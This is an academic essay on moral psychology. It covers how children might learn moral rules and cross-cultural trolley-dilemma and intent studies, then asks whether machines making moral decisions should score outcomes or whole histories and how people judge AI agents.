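The broad rule is close to a rule about outcomes, because it forbids the harm however it comes about. Suppose ten kinds of incident break the narrow rule. The same ten break the broad rule, and so do ten more in which somebody fails to prevent harm. If adults condemn violations at random, the probability of a particular set of n examples under a rule that covers |h| kinds of incident is:

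P(examples | rule) = (1 / |h|)ⁿ

Now suppose a child hears four adults in a row condemn somebody for actively hurting a person. Under the narrow rule, the probability of those four examples is (1/10)⁴, or 1 in 10,000. Under the broad rule it is (1/20)⁴, or 1 in 160,000. The examples are therefore 16 times as likely under the narrow rule. If the child began by thinking the two rules equally likely, she should now be 94% confident in the narrow one, although nobody has told her that letting people get hurt is any less bad.

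Learning rules from examples could explain the omission effect without an innate action principle. In experiments by Nichols and his co-authors, adults learned invented rules from examples of violations. When every example showed someone causing a result, they tended to infer that the rule forbade causing it but not allowing it to remain. However, adults have decades of experience with rules about actions and may have expected another one, so the finding does not establish that a young child would make the same inference.

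The calculation also relies on adults condemning violations at random, which is doubtful, since omissions are harder to prove. Suppose that adults follow the broad rule, but only one in ten of the violations they condemn in front of the child is an omission. A learner who knows this should be much less impressed by a run of actions:

| Condemned actions seen, with no omissions | Confidence in the narrow rule if adults condemn at random | Confidence if one in ten condemned violations would be an omission |
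|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 53% |
| 4 | 94% | 60% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 74% |
| 30 | over 99.9% | 96% |

Children hear far more than 30 reprimands, so they could still learn the narrow rule if none of those reprimands were for omissions. But parents do sometimes scold children for not sharing or not helping. A fuller model would have to count such cases and allow for different rules about different kinds of harm.

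The size principle does not explain why people accept turning the trolley, because the narrow rule forbids that too. A learner would need an even narrower rule, against hurting people on purpose or as a means. She would infer that rule only if nearly all the harm she saw adults condemn was of that kind. But parents also tell children off for knocking over a baby while chasing a ball. Unless the child treats such cases as belonging to a separate rule about carelessness, they are evidence against the narrower rule. Determining whether the evidence favours double effect therefore requires looking at what adults actually condemn.

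A nativist may add, correctly, that Bayesian learners only choose between hypotheses they can already formulate. A child who never considers a rule about means cannot learn it, however many examples she sees. But the concepts she needs may come from her ordinary understanding of action. Cushman and Young's nonmoral stories suggest that this understanding is enough to separate means from side effects. If experience then selects the rule, the innate part is not a moral grammar.

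### Learning from other people

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes goes further and treats some of the mechanisms for following norms as learned. Her paper *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2023) mainly criticises a theory by Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich, who think children learn their society's norms using innate mechanisms that evolved to detect norms, store them and motivate people to follow and enforce them. This nativism is more modest than Mikhail's because it does not require any particular rule to be innate. Its supporters point out that every society has norms, that three-year-olds protest when a puppet plays a game wrongly, and that people in experiments will pay to punish cheats they will never meet again.

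Heyes agrees that norms are universal and essential to human cooperation, but not that people inherit mechanisms specialised for them. She attributes normative thinking and behaviour to implicit and explicit processes. Implicit processes, such as learning from reward, are genetically inherited, but they serve many other purposes and also occur in other species. Explicit processes are specialised for norms, but children build them through social interaction, using their abilities to reason and to think about other minds. She calls a mechanism built this way a "cognitive gadget". Reading is comparable, since it feels automatic to adults although nobody is born with a faculty for it.

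In an earlier article, *Is morality a gadget?*, Heyes (2019) argues that research on moral learning is biased towards nativism, and distinguishes between learning from others and learning about them. A child learns from others when they pass on a moral skill they already have, as when her mother explains why teasing is cruel. If she pushes a boy and discovers that he cries, she learns about him, but no one has passed a moral skill on to her. The learned action values that Cushman describes could come from either kind of learning, but only learning from others would make them part of a culture's inheritance.

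Heyes presents her theory as a framework for further research and does not claim to have shown it is correct. Protests by three-year-olds do not decide between her theory and Sripada and Stich's, because children that age have already had a great deal of social interaction. A more informative experiment would teach children two invented rules, equally simple and taught with equally good examples. One rule would depend on whether a harm is a means to an end, and the other on some arbitrary feature. Mikhail's theory suggests that children should find the first easier to learn. If they did, and the advantage disappeared in a game that used the same distinction but involved no harm, the result would be hard to explain with a general learning account.

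## Whether the rules are shared across cultures

Whether cultures share moral rules is a separate question from where the rules come from, because an innate capacity could produce different rules in different places, and people everywhere could learn the same rule. Nobody expects every moral opinion to be universal. Rebecca Saxe's commentary *Moral status of accidents* points out that killing a bull is a sport in some places and an abomination in others. The claim that people share a moral grammar is about something more abstract, and it could mean at least four things.

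| What all cultures might share | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| The same verdicts | Most people in one society permit an act that most people in another forbid |
| The same ranking of cases | People in some society reliably find Footbridge more acceptable than Bystander |
| The same concepts, with different weights | People in some society never use a distinction, such as that between accident and intention, in any moral judgement |
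| The same principles, with a few settings that each culture fixes | Societies differ by small degrees, or the same people switch settings from case to case |

The idea of settings comes from linguistics. Some languages put the verb before its object and others put it after, and on Chomsky's view a child only has to find out which kind she is hearing. Hauser similarly suggests that each culture selects which killings to punish. The idea of weights is looser. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* (Bentahila, Fontaine and Pennequin, 2021) describes a proposal that compares moral concerns to the sliders of an equaliser, which each culture sets at its own levels. This version is by far the easiest to defend, because to refute it a sceptic would have to find a society that gives one of these concerns no weight in any context.

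### Trolley cases around the world

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected 70,000 people's answers through the Moral Machine website. Visitors saw Bystander, Loop and Footbridge in random order, with pictures and text in one of ten languages, and chose what "the man in blue" should do. The researchers kept only countries where at least 200 people had answered all three.

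The evidence supports the claim about ranking. In all 42 countries, people were most willing to sacrifice the one man in Bystander, less willing in Loop and least willing in Footbridge. The country averages were 81%, 72% and 51%. An earlier project, Many Labs 2, found that people preferred Bystander to Loop in 17 of 19 countries. The two exceptions had small samples and differences that could easily be due to chance.

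The claim about verdicts has not held up. About half of these participants endorsed pushing the man, compared with 11% who called it permissible in Hauser and colleagues' 2007 study. The new study asked what the person deciding should do, rather than whether pushing was permissible. Its participants were also young, which may matter because Awad and colleagues cite evidence that recent generations accept such sacrifices more readily. Since the average is so close to half and countries differ substantially, the majority verdict on the push almost certainly varies by country.

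People in the United States were much more willing to sacrifice the one man than people in China or Japan. Comparing only these countries exaggerates the difference between West and East, because Americans were among the most willing in the West and the Chinese and Japanese were among the least willing in the East. The gap in willingness between Bystander and Loop was similar in every country with a large enough sample. The gap between Loop and Footbridge varied across countries, most of all among those with the largest samples, so the variation isn't just noise.

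Awad and colleagues connect the differences to relational mobility, meaning how easily people in a society can make new friends and leave old ones. People tend to distrust somebody who would sacrifice one person for five, and losing friends does more harm where they are hard to replace. Across 23 countries, relational mobility correlated with willingness to sacrifice in all three stories (0.67 in Bystander, 0.56 in Loop and 0.64 in Footbridge). However, the pattern depends mostly on the Asian countries, and the reported statistics imply there were only six. The explanation also fits poorly with *Small-scale utilitarianism*, which reports high acceptance of such sacrifices among horticulturalists in Nicaragua, who presumably cannot replace their neighbours easily.

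The sample is very large but unrepresentative. Of the roughly 20,000 people who gave demographic details, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had been to college. Young, college-educated people who enjoy online moral puzzles may be more alike across countries than the general populations are, which would make countries look more similar than they are.

Awad and colleagues think that basic cognitive processes, not cultural norms, should explain a universal ranking. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (2025) objects that they offer no evidence for this. Learned action values predict the low position of Footbridge just as well, provided that adults everywhere scold children for pushing. The gap between Bystander and Loop is more useful to Mikhail, because neither story involves pushing anyone or describes the man as a heavy object. But the stories also differ in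 the layout of the track, and the website had no version of Oscar's story to control for that.

### Personal force in three groups of countries

Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, repeated Greene and colleagues' experiments on personal force with 27,502 people in 45 countries, which they grouped into Western, Southern and Eastern clusters. The table shows how far acceptability ratings fell on a nine-point scale, after exclusions.

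| | Western | Southern | Eastern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall due to personal force, trolley story | 0.59 | 1.10 | 0.85 |
| Fall due to personal force, speedboat story | 0.51 | 0.72 | 1.18 |
| Extra fall when force and harm as a means combine, trolley | 1.23 | 1.00 | −0.11 |
| Extra fall when force and harm as a means combine, speedboat | 0.64 | −0.11 | 0.03 |

Personal force lowered acceptability in all three clusters and both stories. The extra effect of combining force with harm as a means was clear only in the West, but this does not show that it is absent elsewhere. The researchers wanted 1,800 people per cluster for this test and, for the trolley story, got only 690 in the South and 323 in the East.

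So few participants remained because the researchers' rules excluded 81% of them, mostly for already knowing this kind of dilemma or failing a check on whether they had read the story carefully. When the researchers included everyone, they found strong evidence of the combined effect in all three clusters for the trolley dilemma, but still only in the West for the speedboat dilemma.

Comprehension may explain part of the difference. The researchers excluded 19% of participants in the Eastern cluster for confusion, compared with 9% in the Western one, and they suspect that some people struggled with a speedboat story written for Americans. Confused people answer more or less at random, which shrinks any difference in answers between stories. A bad translation could therefore look like a cultural difference.

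Bago and colleagues also report an effect of intention in every cluster, but they measured it by comparing Bystander with Drop Man. In Drop Man, the agent needs the victim and also moves him instead of the trolley, so people could be reacting to either difference. The researchers pooled countries into three clusters, so an effect found in every cluster may not hold in all 45 countries. They add that "universal" covers only the cultures they tested, which did not include small-scale societies such as hunter-gatherers.

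### Acts and omissions in a Mayan community

Abarbanell and Hauser (2010), in *Mayan morality*, translated moral dilemmas into Tseltal and put them to people in a rural farming community in Chiapas, southern Mexico. The participants judged harm as a means to be more forbidden than harm as a side effect. But they did not judge harmful acts to be worse than harmful omissions, or harm by direct contact worse than indirect harm.

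This is nearly the reverse of what researchers find in Western samples, where the omission effect is the largest of the three and the means effect is the least reliable. Using the strength of the effects in American data to predict which was most likely to be universal would have given the wrong answer.

According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, Abarbanell and Hauser think the explanation probably lies in the community's "highly intertwined social relations and their associated obligations". Where everyone owes everyone else help, a person who stands by also breaks a duty. Mikhail's model could allow for this by treating the scope of the rescue principle as a setting that is wider in some cultures than in others.

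However, the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron found that participants who distinguished acts from omissions when judging strangers did not do so when judging friends. The rural Maya may have pictured the people in the stories as neighbours. If so, the two groups could be applying the same rule to different relationships, and the Maya might make the distinction in stories about strangers from a distant city. Either way, evidence from one community is enough to cast doubt on a universal omission effect, but establishing a universal means effect would take evidence from many more.

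### Intent in ten societies

Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, tested whether people everywhere excuse accidents. They interviewed 322 people across Los Angeles, the Ukrainian village of Storozhnitsa and eight small-scale societies, including the Hadza of Tanzania, the Himba of Namibia and the people of Yasawa Island in Fiji.

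Each participant heard four stories, in which somebody hit a person, poisoned a village well, took another person's bag or ate a forbidden food. Some stories said whether the act was deliberate or accidental, and others gave the person a motive for doing it or for avoiding it. Participants then rated how bad the act was, how much punishment it deserved and what it would do to the person's reputation.

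Overall, deliberate or motivated acts had five times the odds of a rating one point harsher. The effect of intent depended on the offence:

- Theft: 20 times the odds
- Poisoning the well: 7 times
- Eating a forbidden food: 1.5 times, which may be due to chance

How much intent mattered also depended on the society. It mattered most in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and had no significant overall effect among the Himba or on Yasawa. The Hadza, Himba and Yasawans gave it little or no weight even for poisoning and theft. Societies differed most about intent in theft and least in food taboos, where it hardly mattered to anybody.

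A second set of stories was about possible excuses for hitting someone. People in all ten societies largely excused a man who hit an attacker in self-defence, and a man who hit somebody blocking the way to a bucket he needed to put out a fire. None of the societies excused a man who hit a weak person because he sincerely believed it would toughen that person up. People in Los Angeles accepted mental illness and honest mistakes as good excuses, but people on Yasawa did not accept them.

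Barrett and colleagues conclude that people in every society take some reasons for acting into account, but they reject the stronger claim that intent plays much the same role everywhere. The bucket case is at least as relevant to Mikhail's theory as the accident cases. Double effect cannot excuse the man, because he hits someone as a means of reaching the water, yet people in ten very different societies nearly all excused him. People in Storozhnitsa even thought he deserved some praise. The legal defence of necessity fits these answers better than double effect, the narrower principle Mikhail uses.

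### Whether the answers mean the same thing

The study had about 32 participants per society, and each heard only one of the four versions of the theft story. In an average society, therefore, about eight people judged the deliberate theft and about eight judged the accidental one. The researchers pooled these with the versions about motives, which gave about 16 people on each side of the comparison. With groups this small, the study could easily have missed a modest effect where it found none for one story in one society.

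In *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, a 2016 post on the Cognition and Culture blog, the anthropologist Dan Sperber doubted that words such as "bad", "on purpose" and "punish" match closely enough across languages for researchers to compare the ratings. He noted that the Yasawans gave every act in the first set of stories the same mild rating, and suggested that they may have thought they were supposed to point to the middle of the scale. The theft story was also about strangers, whereas nearly all Yasawans know one another.

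Barrett replied that experienced ethnographers had helped write the stories and checked each translation by translating it back. Participants who called an act bad also tended to want it punished, as one would expect if they were making moral judgements. He conceded that some or even all of the variation might come from people interpreting the stories differently.

In the excuse stories, Yasawans judged self-defence and necessity more leniently than other reasons for hitting someone. They therefore can't have been pointing at the middle of the scale throughout, which answers part of Sperber's complaint. A later study by the psychologist Rita McNamara and others also found that indigenous Fijians on Yasawa judged accidents more harshly than Indo-Fijians and North Americans did. Prompting participants to focus on thoughts changed the Yasawans' judgements more than the other groups'. Yasawans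 evidently can consider what someone was thinking, but may not do so by default.

### Why societies may weigh minds differently

*Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* (Barrett and Saxe, 2021) argues against ranking whole cultures by how much they care about intentions. Barrett, who led the ten-society study, and Saxe think that people everywhere consider intentions in some contexts and ignore them in others, and that these contexts are much the same around the world.

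Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, report that people in Madagascar believe incest brings catastrophe on the whole community, even if the couple did not know they were related. But intent matters when somebody breaks a neighbour's bucket or kills his chicken. An accident calls for an apology and repayment, while a deliberate act leads to a village assembly and punitive damages. An anthropologist who asked only about incest might wrongly conclude that the Malagasy do not care about intent.

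Americans also ignore intent in some contexts. Those without legal training think a driver who unintentionally exceeds the speed limit has still broken the law, and that a business should compensate people it injures by accident. In both countries, people can require someone to repair a harm without accusing them of wrongdoing.

Barrett and Saxe also suggest that societies may agree that reasonable mistakes excuse harm but disagree about which mistakes are reasonable. Where water is scarce, tipping an unknown substance into the well may be unforgivably careless, even for someone who thinks it is harmless. On this explanation, the principle is the same everywhere, but its application depends on local conditions. Researchers could easily test this by asking participants how careful the man should have been.

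One of their statistical arguments is weaker. They point out that, in the ten-society data, the interaction between offence and society explained about twice as much variance as the one between intent and society. But the interaction between offence and society measures disagreement about how bad each offence is, whatever the person intended. The weight of intent varied about as much between societies (0.26) as between offences (0.25), so culture and context both matter a good deal.

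The same Malagasy villager ignores intent in one case and insists on it in the next, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each culture has a fixed setting for intent. Weights that depend on context fit this better. Kupfer and colleagues' 2026 review also lists relational mobility, collectivism and local norms against guessing at other people's thoughts among the influences on how much intent counts. But with this many influences, a theorist can explain almost any pattern after seeing it.

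### The evidence from law

Mikhail also uses comparative law to argue that prohibitions of homicide are universal or nearly so, and that legal systems everywhere draw distinctions based on causation and intention. Legal codes have an advantage over surveys because they record how a society treats real killings and don't depend on people's willingness to engage with hypothetical trolley cases.

A shared ban on killing is weaker evidence of a shared moral faculty than it seems. As Awad and colleagues note, every culture prohibits some homicides, but cultures disagree about which, for instance over what counts as self-defence or provocation. A society that let its members kill one another freely would have trouble lasting, so people could arrive at such a ban independently without any shared moral faculty. Many societies also got their legal codes from colonial powers, either through colonial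 rule or by copying them, so a count of modern states with similar homicide laws overstates the number of independent pieces of evidence.

Older and smaller legal systems avoid some of this problem, but they fit Mikhail's claim about intent less well. Barrett and Saxe report that Cameron Curtin and others searched ethnographic records on 146 societies. Of the 38 with relevant information, 16 (42%) had some rule of strict liability, usually for homicide, under which the penalty was the same whether or not the killer meant to kill. Of the 71 with information on collective guilt, 45 held groups responsible for what a member had done. These shares may be too high, since ethnographers are more likely to write down rules that surprise them.

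People may distinguish murder from an accident even where the law ignores intent. Among the Enga of Papua New Guinea, village courts settle accidents and first offences by compensation, regardless of intent, to restore peace between families who have to go on living together. The same communities hand serious and repeat offenders over to state courts, which require evidence of intent. Laws that distinguish murder from manslaughter are likewise limited evidence of how people judge when no court is involved.

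## From how people judge to how a machine should judge

Computer programs already make decisions that can seriously harm people, such as how to steer a car or whether to foreclose on a mortgage. Some of their designers want them to take account of right and wrong. Research on human moral judgement suggests an argument about what that would require:

1. People's moral verdicts depend on acts and intentions as well as outcomes.
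2. A machine's moral verdicts should match people's, or at least be acceptable to them.
3. So a machine that scores only end results will misjudge some cases.

Different authors have defended different parts of this argument, and the philosopher Peter Railton comes close to its conclusion in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020). He thinks we would not ordinarily let someone insensitive to ethical concerns make decisions that affect people's lives. He defines ethical sensitivity as a reliable capacity to detect and respond to ethically relevant features of "situations, actions, agents, and outcomes". A program that responded only to outcomes would lack most of this capacity.

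*Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) describes a strong and a weak form of the premise that machines should match people. The strong form, which the paper describes as probably infeasible, is to build artificial moral agents that share human values and follow the same moral standards as people. The weak form is only to encode the values that a system's actions should respect. In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) report that much research on aligning AI with human values assumes that the right benchmark is how humans would act in the same situation, an assumption they doubt.

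The evidence about how people judge adequately supports the first premise, at least for omissions and accidents. The argument is easier to challenge on what counts as an end result and on why a machine should have to follow people's moral judgements.

### Scoring end results and scoring histories

Suppose a machine gives every option a number and chooses the highest. The number could depend only on the final state, meaning who is alive when everything is over. It could also depend on the whole history, meaning the sequence of states s and acts a that led there:

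h = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_T)

A machine that scores final states uses only the final state, s_T, while one that scores histories can use anything in the sequence. In the table below, both machines give one point for each survivor, but the one that scores histories also subtracts ten points if the agent commits a battery as a means to an end.

| Act | Final-state score | History score |
|---|---|---|
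| Turn the trolley in Bystander | 5 | 5 |
| Push the man in Footbridge | 5 | 5 − 10 = −5 |

Doing nothing leaves one survivor and scores 1 under either method. Both machines therefore turn the trolley, but only the final-state machine pushes the man.

Philosophers use "consequentializing" to mean restating a theory about duties as an instruction to bring about the best consequences, by counting the act itself as one of them. The economist Amartya Sen similarly distinguished "culmination outcomes", which leave out how a result came about, from "comprehensive outcomes", which include it.

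A machine can maximise a utility function and still refuse to push anyone to their death, if the function takes account of how a result came about. Evidence that people care about acts therefore counts only against maximising a score that ignores this. Even the distinction between final states and histories depends on how the final state is described. If the description includes the fact that the machine pushed the man who died, a function of final states can penalise the push too.

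The move doesn't settle the moral questions. With a penalty of ten, the machine will push the man once there are twelve people on the track, because 12 − 10 is more than 1. The method gives no way to tell whether twelve is the right number. An absolute ban would need an infinite penalty, and then even the smallest chance that an act was a forbidden battery would outweigh any number of lives.

The designer also has to decide whose acts to penalise. If the machine loses ten points for every act of battery, no matter who commits it, the machine will push one man to stop two other people from each pushing somebody. Most people who think pushing is wrong would not accept this, so the penalty has to apply only to the machine's own acts. Even then, the machine might push somebody today to avoid having to push two people next week. Philosophers disagree about whether a theory with so many adjustments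 is still consequentialist, but an engineer does not need to settle that question.

Intentions are harder to include than acts. A record of physical events shows that Ned threw a switch and a man died, but not whether Ned's plan depended on the man. Penalising harm used as a means requires a history that includes the agent's plan, and when the agent is a machine, somebody has to decide what counts as its plan. Some working programs identify the plan by inspecting the steps the machine has computed towards its goal.

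### Why describing people's judgements does not justify them

In the 1970s, the philosophers R. M. Hare and Peter Singer objected to Rawls's practice of testing moral principles against considered judgements. They argued that a principle's agreement with people's opinions shows only what people think, not whether they are right. The opinions may come from upbringing, abandoned religious beliefs, or customs that suited a society long gone.

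Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, objects that projects to build ethics into machines often treat ethics as whatever most people currently believe. He points out that the history of slavery shows that most people can be wrong. A machine that matched majority opinion in a slave society would have approved of slavery.

In *R.M. Hare, Peter Singer, and the Distinction between Empirical and Normative Adequacy*, Mikhail (2011) answers Hare and Singer by distinguishing between describing people's moral sense and justifying its principles. An empirically adequate theory of that moral sense still needs further argument to show that the principles are justified. On Mikhail's reading, Rawls never supposed that describing the principles was enough to justify them.

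This is a good defence of moral grammar as a science, but it doesn't support the argument about machines. That argument is about how a machine *should* judge, so it needs normative adequacy, and the experiments provide evidence only of empirical adequacy.

Rawls's idea that people may revise their judgements once they see the principles behind them helps connect how people judge to how a machine should judge. A machine has more reason to follow a distinction that people still endorse after discovering that they rely on it than one they disown. The distinction between acting and failing to act passes this test fairly well. The distinction based on physical contact does worse, because many of Cushman and colleagues' participants were unwilling to defend it.

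Matching people could also mean matching what they do instead of what they think is right, which is worse. Marcus Arvan warns in *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics* that a machine that learned moral concepts from human behaviour would probably copy human failings, including theft and murder. He expects it to magnify them if it is also more capable than people.

### Greene's debunking argument

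Greene goes further than Hare and Singer by arguing that psychology gives us positive reasons to distrust some intuitions. People object to pushing the man off the footbridge partly because it involves personal force, which hardly anyone would defend as a moral reason. Greene concludes that their reaction is poor evidence that pushing is wrong, and that we should give more weight to the number of lives. Singer made an evolutionary version of this argument in 2005, claiming that people react strongly to a shove and hardly at all to a switch because our ancestors could kill each other only at close range.

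If the argument works, a machine that scores end results may judge the footbridge case better than most people do. The philosopher Selim Berker replied in 2009 that the neuroscience contributes nothing to the argument. The conclusion depends on the claim that muscular force is morally irrelevant, which is a moral intuition, not something brain scans could show.

Greene can accept that he needs a moral premise. His experiments are still useful because they showed that force influenced participants' judgements without their knowing it, and nobody can ask whether an influence is legitimate before learning that it exists. But Berker is right that people who reject the premise have no reason to accept the conclusion.

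The argument also covers less than it seems to. In the 2006 stories, people rated harm as a means worse than harm as a side effect even when the agent used no force. Discrediting the influence of force doesn't discredit that smaller difference, or the distinction between murder and an honest mistake, which doesn't depend on force. A debunker also has to treat both sides alike, because the habit of counting lives has its own history in evolution or upbringing. An intuition isn't trustworthy merely because it favours saving more lives.

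Another answer comes from Railton, who thinks that ordinary intuitive judgements may come from general-purpose learning, which picks up ethically relevant structure from years of watching people interact. If so, an intuition may contain information that the person can't put into words. But people learn about pushing in places like playgrounds and crowded corridors, where it doesn't save lives. Their experience is a good guide to most pushes, but it may not be reliable for the footbridge case.

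Personal force is an especially poor candidate for copying into a machine. Greene and colleagues define it in terms of the agent's muscles, but robots use motors. Designers who wanted to reproduce the effect would have to decide whether pushing someone with a robot arm is more like pushing them by hand or dropping them through a trapdoor, and they couldn't determine that from the human data.

### Whether people hold machines to human norms

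Acceptability is a less demanding standard than moral truth. People who have to live with a machine have some claim to a say in how it behaves, even if their moral views are mistaken, and they may refuse to use one that appals them. But a machine that follows human norms is acceptable only if people want machines to follow those norms, which experiments can test.

In 2015, the psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues published two online experiments with 316 people. In the scenario, four miners are on a runaway train that will hit a wall, and either a repairman or a repair robot can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one miner. According to the review in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, by Yuyan Zhang and colleagues, participants thought the sacrifice more permissible for the robot, and far fewer called it wrong when the robot made it. They blamed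 the repairman considerably more for diverting the train than for leaving it alone, but blamed the robot almost equally for either choice.

The difference in how people blame humans and robots has held up better than the difference in the norms they apply to them. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz found in three more studies that people blamed robots more for inaction and humans more for action. In *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz found in three studies of a national security dilemma that people applied the same norms to humans and artificial agents but blamed them to different degrees. Chen and Xie report that Malle's group concluded in 2025, from thirteen studies, that people apply much the same norms to both but blame humans less than robots for doing nothing. It is easy to sympathise with a man who cannot bring himself to throw the switch, and perhaps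 harder to sympathise with a robot that fails to throw it.

These stories are all versions of Bystander or close to it. The argument depends more on whether people also object when a machine uses somebody as a means, and the evidence on that is mixed. In a story by Scheutz and Malle, the agent deliberately uses one person to save four. Participants judged this worse than doing nothing, whether the agent was a man or a robot. PsyPost's *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents* covers an experiment by Zhang's team in which people condemned the action in Footbridge more than the one in Bystander, and thought it equally wrong for a human and an AI. But Chen and Xie cite a 2023 study by Chu and Liu in which more people thought a robot should make such a sacrifice than thought a human should. People seem to apply the distinction to machines too, though they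 may give it less weight.

### Judging humans by intentions and machines by outcomes

In *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, the physicist César Hidalgo describes dozens of experiments in which thousands of Americans judged the same event as the work of a person or of a machine. In one scenario an excavator accidentally digs up a grave, and in another a tsunami alert fails to warn a town. People were less forgiving of machines than of humans when the harm was accidental, especially if somebody got hurt.

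The team then modelled ratings of wrongness from ratings of harm and intention. Wrongness rose almost entirely with harm when a machine had acted, and with harm multiplied by intention when a human had. Hidalgo summarises this as "People judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes." If an accident scores 0.9 for harm and 0.1 for intention, on scales from 0 to 1, the product is only 0.09, so people would judge a human who caused it much less harshly than a machine, for which the harm score of 0.9 is almost all that counts.

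This finding may not support building machines that attend only to outcomes. If participants thought that none of the machines intended much, the data can't show how people would judge a machine that clearly had intentions. The finding is also about what people blame machines for, so it doesn't follow that they want machines to judge people by outcomes.

Other results also fit the slogan badly:

- In eight experiments with 3,752 people, *Innocence over utilitarianism* found that people thought better of a robot that rescued one innocent accident victim than of a robot that rescued the two people who had caused the accident. A count of survivors favours the two, and who was at fault is a fact about the past.
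- Chen and Xie cite Kneer and Viehoff (2025), who found that when resources are scarce, people more often want an AI than a human to put fairness ahead of total welfare.
- *The AI Double Standard* (2024) cites a study by Stuart and Kneer in which people were less willing to blame an AI for a bad outcome than for a neutral one. They suggest that after a bad outcome, people look for a human to hold responsible.
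- Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found that blame depended on whether an agent had violated a norm, and that this effect was the same for humans and machines.

Many people would prefer machines not to make moral decisions at all. Bigman and Gray, in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, report nine studies covering driving, law, medicine and war, and attribute the aversion partly to the belief that machines lack a complete mind. No choice of utility function would satisfy someone who objects for that reason. Seeing one AI act immorally can also make people think worse of AIs in general. *The AI Double Standard* found this effect for AIs but not for humans.

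### When people remember the programmer

Chen and Xie suspected that when people judge a robot differently from a human, the reason may be that they overlook the people who programmed it. In August 2025, they gave each of 1,002 American adults one of four versions of the runaway mine train story.

| Whom participants judged | Diverting is permissible | Should divert |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
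| A repair robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A repair robot that engineers have programmed | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers deciding how to program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

The results did not fit this suspicion well. Participants judged the robot and the repairman much alike in the story without the engineers, and mentioning the engineers lowered approval of the robot by about nine percentage points. For the engineers, permissibility fell by about eight points, which was only borderline significant (p = 0.050 against the repairman and 0.053 against the robot). This single experiment had about 250 people per version, and the results are close enough to the significance threshold that a replication could easily fail.

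If the effect is real, "match people's judgements" could mean at least three things: following the norms for a human deciding in the moment, for a machine deciding in the moment, or for someone who programs a machine in advance. Chen and Xie suggest that participants may dislike turning a tragic exception into a standing policy, or may object to letting a machine decide at all. They call the shift "deontological", but someone who simply dislikes machines that kill would give the same answers without following any principle about duties.

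The omission effect may be weaker for machines, judging by the participants' written explanations. The difference between killing and letting die was the main theme for about 14% of those who judged the repairman and 12% of those who judged the engineers, but only 7% in each of the two groups that judged the robot. A language model coded the explanations, and Chen and Xie treat these figures as tentative.

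It also matters whether people are asked what the agent should do or what is permissible. Of their 1,002 participants, 89 said the agent should divert the train even though it was impermissible, and 43 said it was permissible but that the agent should not do it. A machine trained on answers to one question would mispredict about one in eight participants' answers to the other.

### Predicting, judging and acting

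Much of the disagreement about what a machine should copy comes from treating three tasks as one: predicting what people will say about an act, judging someone's conduct, and choosing how to act. According to *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026), language models favour fairness when asked what is right, but predict that humans will favour loyalty. When the models choose for themselves, they follow their own judgements of what is right.

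Suppose Grace puts poison in her friend's coffee, believing it is sugar. A machine that has to *predict* people's reactions should expect them to blame her somewhat more than if the powder had been harmless. It should account for every bias that affects their judgement and for where they live, since people on Yasawa excuse accidents less readily than people in Los Angeles. Debunking arguments are irrelevant to prediction, because a bad reason for a verdict is still a cause of it. Where people disagree, the machine should estimate what percentage will reach each verdict. Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* gives a practical reason to build such a machine, which is that people's norms and their assumptions about one another's minds make their behaviour much easier to predict.

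A machine that has to *judge* Grace should not simply repeat that prediction. Most people who compare a lucky and an unlucky agent side by side think them equally blameworthy, so they would disown the extra blame for bad luck. In a starker example, from a study Hidalgo describes, people condemned a student more strongly for throwing a bottle at a protest if he belonged to the opposing political movement. A machine that predicts human judgements well has to reproduce that bias, which a good judge must not share. But a judge must still consider intentions. A machine that looked only at who got hurt would convict Grace and acquit a poisoner who had picked up the sugar by mistake, and it is hard to find a moral theory or a population that would support those verdicts on the two women's conduct.

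Suppose a kitchen robot is holding the unlabelled powder. It isn't assigning blame, and it must act on probabilities before it knows the outcome. Its good intentions won't protect the friend, so it should estimate how likely the powder is to be poison and not use it if in doubt. For a machine *choosing its own acts*, Hidalgo's finding is a practical warning that people will not excuse the harm just because the machine meant well.

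A machine that has to choose also needs more than a list of forbidden acts. In Mikhail's model, the passer-by in Bystander may throw the switch or leave it alone, but a machine at the switch has to do one or the other. Arvan uses an example from the film *I, Robot*, in which a robot at a car crash can save either a detective or a child. It saves the detective because the child's chance of survival is slightly lower, and the detective never forgives it. Arvan thinks that giving the child's life more weight would not solve the problem, because any principle with a rigid interpretation will sometimes produce results that most people reject, while a looser interpretation lets the machine find loopholes. He may be right, but a scene in a film is weak evidence for a claim about every possible principle.

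Sparrow's objection would remain even if the machine always gave the right answer. He imagines Adam, who must decide whether doctors should keep his father alive or let him die so that his organs can save three other people. Adam consults an app that accurately reproduces the advice of a panel of ethics experts, does what it recommends, and sleeps soundly. Sparrow thinks Adam has been foolish, unlike someone who uses an app to calculate mortgage payments, because the decision about his father and any remorse over it remain Adam's own. This is persuasive about Adam, who has time to think, but a driverless car about to crash cannot hand the decision back to a person. Sparrow accepts that his argument may be a reason not to use AI in roles where no human can take responsibility for the choice.

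## Programming intention and double effect

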